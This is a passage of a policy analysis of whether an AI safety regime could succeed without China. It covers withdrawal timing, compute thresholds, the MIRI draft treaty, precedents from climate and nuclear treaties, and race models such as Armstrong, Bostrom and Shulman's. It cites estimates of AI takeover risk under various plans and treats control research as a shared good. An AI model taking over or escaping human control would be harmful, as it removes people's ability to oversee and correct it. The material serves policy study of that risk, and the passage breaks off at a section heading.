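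He notes that the period could change if construction became faster, or if signatories could reliably predict or prevent an increase in an outsider's compute. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, because governments have disputed whether other countries were entitled to use such clauses.

China already has large data centres, so the time it takes to build one would give members little warning. They would have to track the lag itself and announce their exit early, because the lag would keep shrinking during the notice period. Suppose again that members run at half speed with a seven-month lag, that China does not slow down, and that defenders need three months. The lag would shrink to three months after eight months. If exit required four months' notice, members would have to announce it after four months, when the lag was still five months. If China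 slowed to three-quarters speed, they could wait until the fifteenth month.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, with a possible extension of two. A regime without China could not run at half speed for nearly that long. To make a seven-month lag last five years, members would have to run at about 88% of full speed if none of the Chinese laboratories' progress came from the leaders, or about 77% if half of it did. This suggests that limits should be mild or able to change quickly.

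AI Futures Project favours adjustable limits. The government would start with the lowest level of risk that the United States could achieve alone, tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China accelerated. This avoids leaving a treaty and rejoining it later, but companies would have a constant incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress. A laboratory that had stopped training would also need time to produce a stronger model once the rules allowed it.

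### What one researcher thinks a longer lead would buy

How much a longer lag helps prevent loss of control depends on what researchers can achieve in the extra time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the last.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | His estimate of takeover risk |
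|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years | Between A and E |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Little beyond what the team can get | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% |

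The current lag falls within the range for Plan C. A regime that excluded China and tightened controls on chips and distillation might reach the lower end of the range for Plan B. Plan A needs cooperation from China, or at least from every country that could build such systems.

These are one researcher's judgements, not experimental results. Greenblatt's plans differ in effort as well as time, so the fall from 75% to 7% does not measure the effect of extra months alone. A company with nine months and no interest in safety would be closer to Plan E than to Plan C.

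In a similar illustration from AI Futures Project, outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and at around 40% under a strict domestic regime that keeps the United States ahead of China. The researchers chose these figures as examples and describe themselves as highly uncertain. If the real risks were close to these, a regime without China would greatly reduce expected harm, but it would not contain the risk, because the remaining danger would be higher than any other industry would accept.

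### Abilities that nobody can defend against

Some abilities may have no adequate defence. If a model let a small group make a pathogen that no vaccine or treatment could stop in time, a seven-month lag would only postpone the disaster. A relative standard would not help in such cases, because no lag would be long enough to develop a defence.

Toner concedes that her approach might fail if AI advanced very fast, if several threats arrived together, or if a new technique suddenly made already public models much more dangerous. She still prefers it to indefinite non-proliferation, partly because she doubts that strict controls would work for long.

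One reply is that members can still obstruct an attack at other stages. Even without a cure, officials can detect an outbreak early and distribute masks. These measures might not stop the attack, but they could turn a global catastrophe into a smaller one.

Delay also has some value even when no defence is coming. Suppose an ability brings a 2% chance of catastrophe every year once it is public. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years is about 18% if the ability becomes public now and 15% if members can delay it for two years. That reduction is small, and the remaining risk is still far too high for anyone who wants to keep it below 1%.

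Members can also decline to create an AI ability that has no defence, which would leave Chinese laboratories to find it without a leader's example. Those laboratories might still find it, and members would then have neither a lead nor much experience of the danger. Only an absolute limit on outside capability is good enough for such an ability, and a regime could not enforce one for long without China.

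Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have long adapted to powerful tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people. For this risk, the lag helps only if researchers can work out how to control such machines before it ends. If Lifland is right that this would take many years, no lag a regime could plausibly secure would be long enough. Amodei is more optimistic and expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Which of them is right matters more to the relative standard than whether the lag is five months or eight.

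### What members would need to watch

A regime that relied on China's lag would need to measure it continuously, and members can see some things in China much more easily than others.

| What to watch | What it would tell members | How visible it is from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of published Chinese models | How much of the lag remains in hacking, biology and AI research | Good, since anyone can download and test them |
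| Chinese models kept private | The true lag | Poor without cooperation or intelligence |
| Chips and data centres, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad | Whether Chinese research is about to accelerate | Fair for large sites, poor for smuggled chips |
| Distillation and theft | How far Chinese progress depends on the leaders | Fair, since members' companies can inspect their own traffic |
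| The cost of running a dangerous model | When small groups will be able to use it | Good |

Tests would have to cover each dangerous ability separately, and AI Futures Project recommends keeping some of the tests private. Testers should also train a published model further in the skill they are measuring, as an attacker might, to find out how capable it could become.

Compute matters because it gives earlier warning than a finished model does. AI Futures Project uses the term "dark compute" for chips that an agreement does not monitor, and under a regime without China, almost all Chinese chips would be dark compute. Satellite images can show a new data centre or power station, but they can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a model or serving customers.

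Members would have to allow for Chinese models they cannot see. If Chinese laboratories kept their best models private for two months longer than members assumed, a lag that looked like five months would be three. A regime that needed three months to prepare its defences would then have no margin, and its members might not find out until the models were released.

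## How much of the world's compute and how many states a regime needs

A regime without China can't inspect Chinese laboratories, so its success depends heavily on what its members can achieve among themselves. In some parts of AI safety, one country's work can protect everyone, while in others a single outsider can undo what all the members do. Economists studied this difference long before anyone applied it to AI.

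### Whose effort counts

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the smallest or the largest contribution can determine the amount instead. If each household on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. If several teams look for a cure for a disease, everyone benefits from the best result and the other teams' work adds little.

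All of these patterns occur in AI safety. The chance of an accident at some frontier laboratory depends roughly on the sum of the risks from each project. Keeping dangerous weights away from attackers depends on the least careful publisher. Finding a method for controlling a powerful AI system depends on the best effort, because one team can publish the method for everyone.

Hirshleifer also found that free riding does the least damage when the smallest contribution determines the outcome, because a household that neglects its wall floods itself too. It does the most damage when the largest contribution determines the outcome, because everyone hopes that someone else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. A club of rich countries could therefore do control research well, but each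 member would be tempted to leave it to the others. A regime could solve this by charging its members for the research.

The sea wall comparison suggests that Beijing would match other countries' restraint in publishing model weights if it valued the resulting protection as much as they do. Beijing does worry about terrorists and criminals using AI, but Chinese firms win customers by publishing their models, as if one household earned money from the gap in its wall.

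Outsiders also matter only if they can cause harm. A ban on training frontier models can work without Laos's signature, because nobody in Laos could train one.

### Why treaties stay small or shallow

No outside authority can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty, so staying has to be in each member's interest. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that meet this condition, and Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a simple model to explain why they tend to disappoint.

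In an invented example of the model, ten identical countries can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopter 2.5 units and gives every country, including the adopter, 1 unit of benefit. A country that acts alone loses 1.5 units. Two countries acting together lose 0.5 each, while three gain 0.5 each.

A treaty among three countries is stable because if one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. If a fourth country joined, any member could leave and the other three would still gain by continuing. The country that left would then get 3 units without acting, instead of the 1.5 it gets as a member. Larger treaties are unstable for the same reason, so membership falls back to three, even though each country would gain 7.5 units if all ten acted.

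Now suppose that the measure costs 9.5 units. Countries gain only if all ten act, and then only 0.5 each. A treaty among all ten is stable because it would collapse if any country left. Barrett's general result is that a treaty can include almost everyone only when there is little to gain from it.

This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because firms in two countries build nearly all frontier models. A treaty with two or three members could cover most of the dangerous work if it included the right countries.

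However, Barrett's model leaves out rivalry. A country that stayed out of an AI regime would benefit from the members' caution and might also overtake them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the temptation to stay out, and adds that a government's commitments may not survive an election. For example, President Trump rescinded the 2023 order that required American developers to share safety information with the government.

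In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) agrees that climate coalitions tend to be "either small or shallow" if they can't penalise outsiders. In his simplified model, ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

His solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. The tariff is meant to make staying out cost more than joining. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract many members as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton.

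Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimated how much of the benefit of ideal worldwide carbon pricing different trade policies could achieve. Border taxes based on the carbon in imports would achieve only 3.4%, while a club like Nordhaus's, which penalises countries for staying out, would achieve 33% to 68%.

An AI regime would therefore need to withhold something that outsiders want, without much harm to its members. Advanced chips suit this purpose well for the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, whose data-centre plans depend on them. Withholding chips is a weaker threat against China, because the United States has restricted its access to the best ones since 2022. Members would instead have to offer China chips in return for joining, but Beijing has been discouraging its companies from buying some of the American chips they are allowed to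 have.

General tariffs on China would be risky. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible, and that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair treaty could start a trade war. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures over accusations of distillation.

### What other treaties required

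Many treaties have a minimum participation threshold, meaning they take effect only once enough members, or members with enough combined weight, have joined. The threshold assures early members that they won't bear the burden alone.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | Took effect in 1970; China and France joined in 1992 |
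| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption | Took effect in 1989; now almost universal |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | Opened for signature in 1996; still not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases | 55 states, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Took effect in 2005, without the United States |

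A threshold also gives bargaining power to any country whose membership is needed to reach it. After the United States, the largest emitter among the industrial countries, refused to ratify Kyoto, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. According to Barrett, Russia took part because it received more emission allowances than it needed. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs. Kyoto reached its threshold, but these concessions reduced its effect. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, and by 2005 they were 25% above it.

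The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until certain named states ratify it, and it is still not in force. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. An AI treaty that needed both Washington and Beijing to take effect might be delayed just as long. The test ban has nevertheless had some influence. Its monitoring stations operate around the world, and in the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons.

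The Montreal Protocol worked much better. It bans members from trading the harmful chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. Barrett reports that the threat of the ban was enough, so members never had to impose it. From 1990 the treaty also paid developing countries' costs of complying, and China joined the following year.

An AI regime would lack some of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements, whereas a frontier laboratory has no safe substitute ready to sell. The protocol's members considered banning products that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them, but experts found this impracticable. Customs officers would find it at least as hard to recognise software written with an unregulated model.

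The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for leaving China out, because it began with only three of the five countries that then openly had nuclear weapons. The treaty probably kept some countries from getting nuclear weapons. But in the early 1980s, while still outside the treaty, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design. A Chinese laboratory could spread a dangerous AI model much more easily by publishing its weights.

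An AI treaty could take effect once its members held a set share of the world's AI compute, as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The United States has about 72% of AI compute, so a two-thirds threshold could be met by the United States alone and could not be met without it. China has about a tenth, so a threshold above 90% would give it a veto. At 85%, the treaty could take effect without China if the United States and most of the other countries with AI compute joined.

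### Why 85% coverage can be too little

Compute coverage, the share of the world's AI compute under a regime's rules, is a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a regime covers 85% of the world's compute, and a dangerous training run would take 2% of the world's compute for three months. Whether anyone outside the regime could carry it out depends on how the remaining 15% is divided.

| Outsiders | Share of world compute each | Time for one outsider to finish the run |
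|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 5 weeks |
| 15 | 1% | 6 months |
| 150 | 0.1% | 5 years |

If three outsiders each have 5% of the world's compute, any of them could complete the run. If the same 15% is split evenly among 150 outsiders, none could complete it alone in a useful time, and 20 of them would have to pool all their chips to do it in three months. Pooling would be difficult for companies in different countries but easier for companies that answer to the same government.

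Better training methods would gradually weaken this protection. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, an outsider with 0.1% of the world's compute could wait about three years and then finish the run in three months, without buying another chip. If its compute also doubled every year, the wait would be less than two years.

If Beijing assembled all of China's compute for one project, the dangerous training run would take less than three weeks. A regime that covered 90% of the world's compute, with China holding the other 10%, could therefore be less safe than one that covered 70%, if the other 30% were spread among thousands of universities and small firms.

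The share of the world's compute that a regime covers also doesn't determine how many chips remain outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, 85% coverage leaves three million outside. If the world's stock triples and coverage rises to 95%, three million are still outside.

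It is more useful to compare the most compute any one outsider could assemble with the amount a dangerous run needs. Nobody knows that amount, so governments would have to decide how cautious to be.

### What the MIRI draft requires

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI is very cautious. It aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which could take decades.

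The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to agree.

The draft would require governments to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach the banned level, but a thousand would need only 12 days. The draft therefore requires governments to find chips already in use as well as track new ones. It also restricts research into better training methods, which would otherwise keep reducing the compute a dangerous run needs.

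The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, each with a veto. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

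Only members could own dangerous quantities of AI chips or the equipment to make them. If anyone, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them with military strikes. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, stop once the threat had ended, and not use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

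MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country. It concedes that one reckless project outside the agreement could make everyone else's caution useless, and that partial membership slows careful countries while others race ahead. But it expects most outsiders to lack the means for such a project. Members would control the supply of new chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members' citizens could not legally fund, teach or host banned research anywhere, and intelligence agencies would watch for secret projects.

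### Whether the argument works if China stays out

MIRI's argument assumes that China is a founding member, and its examples of how to treat outsiders are North Korea and Iran. In their draft, Scher and colleagues give good reasons to believe that any viable agreement needs both the United States and China.

Denying chips to China would be much harder than denying them to a small state. China already has millions of H100-equivalents and makes some chips of its own. Chip controls can delay its labs, as they do now, but the draft would have to stop them completely.

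The cap on training would make matters worse because Chinese laboratories could catch up and then move ahead while the members' own rules prevented them from responding. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The penalties would be weak or dangerous. Sanctions would hurt many members because they trade heavily with China, and China could veto any Security Council resolution. Sanctions also failed to stop North Korea, a far weaker country, from building nuclear weapons. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war. The draft asks members not to treat such attacks as provocations, but China would have made no such promise.

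The argument for partial membership therefore fails if China is the non-member. A complete halt depends on every capable country complying, so China's absence would harm this kind of regime most. Rules that reduce accidents in members' laboratories would still have some value. Members could also keep parts of the draft that work against smaller states, such as chip tracking and a ban on their citizens helping prohibited projects.

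MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) offers reasons China might join. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It suggests the agreement might be possible if one of the two powers were fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other had serious doubts about its safety.

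One weakness of the comparison, which MIRI partly acknowledges, is that the danger from AI is less obvious than an invading army. Stalin allied with Britain only after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union. With superintelligence, waiting for an attack could be fatal, so both governments would have to act on a warning.

Scher and colleagues imagine the two countries reaching such an agreement in stages. The countries would first make joint promises and track their own chips, then set up communication channels and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be part of the second stage.

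### An allied project instead

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers what the United States and its allies could build without China. He sees the advantage of a single body that includes every frontier country, but thinks hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage make one unlikely.

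He proposes an international agency that would set safety standards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that met the standards could import large numbers of the best chips. This would be a club like Nordhaus's, with chips as the reward for joining.

The agreement could work with few founding members. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59. Those chip suppliers are concentrated in the United States and a few of its allies. He also argues that, unlike the existing controls, the agreement would let China regain access to advanced chips by meeting the standards.

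His paper is from September 2024, and its description of chip smuggling as relatively small looks too optimistic beside Epoch AI's later estimate.

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and Western companies to train frontier models together. He bases it on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allied countries helped to pay for an American-led combat aircraft. The computing clusters would be in the United States under government security, and the US government would make the main decisions.

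Compared with leaving development to private companies or to the US government alone, he ranks this project first for legitimacy, safety and keeping the peace, second for security, and last for feasibility. Replacing several competing laboratories with one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The members could also share the cost of control research, where free riding is likely to be worst.

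Belfield thinks allies could also make the project less alarming to Beijing, because the United States would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret if it needed other governments' cooperation. The project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments without giving away technical secrets.

Feasibility looks like a serious obstacle in late 2026, since Washington has not even signed the Paris Call. Belfield also wants the project to grow in stages, starting with a pilot and then training larger models. It would absorb the remaining private and national projects only in the fourth stage, and agreements with adversaries would come last. Until the fourth stage, the allied project would be one more frontier developer, and its main safety benefit would still be years away.

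## Whether exclusion would speed up the race

Premise 6 is the worry that a regime without China would alarm Beijing whatever its members did, and that Chinese laboratories would respond by working faster or taking less care. In the invented example, those laboratories' yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to rise from 2% to 6% to cancel the regime's reduction in risk. Belfield thinks allied governments could make an American-led project less alarming to Beijing.

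### The security dilemma

Two countries that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure they are for defence and buys more of its own, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. The political scientist John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

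Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a country is using AI for defence or attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show how the model is being used. Members of a regime might restrict chips to gain time for safety research, and Beijing could reasonably see the restrictions as a plan to keep China weak. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

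*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the security dilemma to Amodei, who helps the US government partly because he fears a Chinese lead. But the security dilemma describes countries that would stop competing if they felt safe, and Amodei and Bessent think China would use a lead to dominate others. If they are right, reassuring Beijing would not end the race, and restraint would mainly help China win it.

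### What each team in a race chooses

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

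Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to 0.3, which would give the runner-up an average payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to lower its safety level. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

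Both sides of the argument about China appear in that formula, since a longer lead makes the leader safer and greater enmity makes it less safe. If exclusion raised enmity by a fifth, members would have to lengthen their lead by a fifth to stay as careful as before.

The risk also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution.

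| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' positions in the race raises the risk because a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win. The same cut gives a team that knows no one's position, including its own, only a slightly better chance. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the positions than for each to know only its own.

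A regime that made five competing teams behave like two would lower the risk from 45% to 42% in the last column, even if it doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge. But under most of the rules now being discussed, American companies would still compete for customers, so a real regime would only partly reduce the number of racers.

Rules can also require more safety from a leader than its lead allows. In the example with a lead of 0.3, suppose a law required the leader to keep a safety level of 0.7. The runner-up could then win with a level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to about 60%. If the law required complete safety, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30%, because a slower leader gives the runner-up less need to hurry. Members would lose the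 race, the outcome Johnson and Bessent fear, but the risk of an accident would be lower than without the law.

### What later models changed

Later work has cast doubt on the warning about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. States that learn about their rivals may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Overall, the race is usually less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. It is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

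In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a follower in a race may use a risky technology while it is still behind if it is both highly hostile and capable. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the technology until it catches up. Chinese laboratories are certainly capable, and exclusion could make China hostile enough to take the risk, so this finding is the best theoretical support for premise 6. An experiment on a simplified race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also links falling behind to unsafe choices.

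Other models study whether rivals can agree to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm continues in the hope that another will stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the gap between a company's internal and released models, which means rivals see each advance late. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews several of these models, notes that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. This problem would be severe for a regime without China, because nobody could inspect what Chinese laboratories kept private.

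Restraint without a treaty looks more plausible in some models. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats development as a series of rounds. A team that works unsafely earns more but may be caught, in which case nobody uses its products in that round. Members of the regime could similarly refuse to buy AI services from careless foreign companies, though this would not stop terrorists. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and the loser of a safe race keeps part of the benefit. If that part is large enough, both countries can prefer the moratorium out of self-interest.

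Most race models fit the United States and China poorly because they leave out China's shortage of chips. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies its results to the two countries, assumes equal players who learn about safety at the same rate. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so its laboratories would need more money, more chips for each project or fewer precautions to speed up.

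### How Chinese officials and engineers reacted

Exclusion could convince Beijing that the regime aimed to dominate China. Amodei gave Beijing reason to think so in September, when his essay on pacing the frontier proposed measures that he said would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

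Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In an editorial, the Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

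Three days before the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony." The ministry was responding to the American agencies' charges about distillation, and it offered constructive talks in the same statement (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Chinese experts mostly doubted Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow its development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company looks more valuable when people see its technology as decisive for national security. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow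 down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Quotes in state media are weak evidence of what Beijing will do, because the outlets choose whom to quote and would probably attack any American plan that restricted China. The opinions of Chinese engineers may be better evidence of enmity. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He also wrote that he had to join the arms race because other companies would carry on even if he held up his own company's work.

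Zhang observes that Chinese technologists used to believe they shared aims with their American counterparts, and that many now see only hostility to China. Those who do might be less willing to adopt American safety methods or delay a model at an American company's request. But Liu's argument about other companies would apply equally if they were all Chinese.

FP Analytics, a research group, warned in a 2025 report cited by Bauschard that Beijing might even act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A long American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. This danger depends on China believing that the lead would soon become permanent, so a regime that visibly slowed its members would reduce the danger, while tighter chip controls might increase it.

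### What the chip controls changed

Pressure might also push China to build its own chips, though it was already trying to do so before the October 2022 export controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015, set targets for making more of the country's chips at home. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Anthropic cites the chip programmes as evidence that the controls did not create China's ambitions.

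Spending did grow afterwards. The fund's second round, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, 47% more than the first. Its third, in 2024, raised 344 billion, 69% more than the second. The five-year intervals suggest that a third round was due anyway, but its size and its timing, less than two years after the controls, fit the idea that Beijing increased its effort. Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so the second round came under American pressure too.

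China's purchases of chipmaking machines rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of the buying was stockpiling ahead of tighter rules. Export controls also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Beijing has added to that demand by discouraging purchases of the American chips that remain legal.

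So far this extra effort has not closed the gap. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's this year and will be 2% in 2027. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company doubted that importing American chips would slow China's move to its own chips. If he is right, selling more chips to China would help its laboratories now without making it less independent later. The controls might still look worse in the 2030s if the investment they prompted gave China a complete supply chain. A regime meant to last decades, unlike one meant to last five years, would have to account for that possibility.

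### What China might stop sharing or holding back

Exclusion could end useful contacts. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. If it also suspended talks on AI, members would lose a way to warn of accidents and to learn which dangers Chinese laboratories had found. By the logic of Emery-Xu and colleagues, they might also lose the reassurance of knowing how far apart the two sides are in the race. Scientists could keep some contact going without their governments, as they did for the Singapore Consensus, but they could not inspect a company.

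Exclusion might also weaken Chinese companies' reasons for restraint. A firm that hopes to sell abroad gains from a reputation for safety, and each ban on its products reduces that gain. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). However, Z.ai was already under American export restrictions when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to work on safeguards, so the evidence is ambiguous.

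Much of what restrains Chinese laboratories, such as Beijing's fear of terrorism and the companies' own need for obedient systems, does not depend on membership in the regime. ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Exclusion might weaken other restraints, but if Chinese laboratories now spend little on preventing loss of control, they can't cut that spending by much. The greater loss would be the improvements they might have made if relations were better.

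### The case that a lead permits caution

People who favour keeping China behind argue that a close race is the main danger. Anthropic's May 2026 paper illustrates this argument with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and acts against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match their big advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. More countries adopt American AI, and the United States uses its position to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

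In the other scenario, Washington does nothing more, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing spreads them through its economy and armed forces faster than democracies spread theirs, and sells cheap models and older chips to poorer countries. Anthropic argues that this kind of race would harm safety, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate.

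The argument agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the level of safety a leader can maintain is proportional to its lead. Lengthening the lead from seven months to 12 would increase it by about 70%, so enmity would have to rise by about 70% to cancel the benefit to the leader's safety. That comparison is rough, since nobody can measure enmity and the model counts only the winner's accidents. A less careful follower could still cause a disaster later.

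Recent events give the argument some support. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI paused part of its training in July, when both companies were months ahead of any Chinese laboratory. These decisions would have been harder with a Chinese rival about to overtake them. They might also have been easier if the two companies had not been competing with each other, since each company's closest rivals are American.

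A lead also makes no one safer unless the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's better scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the United States has not used much of it that way. In September President Trump rejected calls to slow down because the United States was ahead and he wanted "to keep it that way", The Straits Times reported. Chip controls could therefore lengthen the lead without making AI development more cautious, unless a regime required its members to use the lead to slow down.

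Amodei's September essay proposes using up the lead. A regime can also stop American companies from racing each other, which a lead alone can't do. Rules for members therefore serve a different purpose from pressure on China, and a long lead without rules might reduce risk very little.

### Whether pressure ends talks or brings them about

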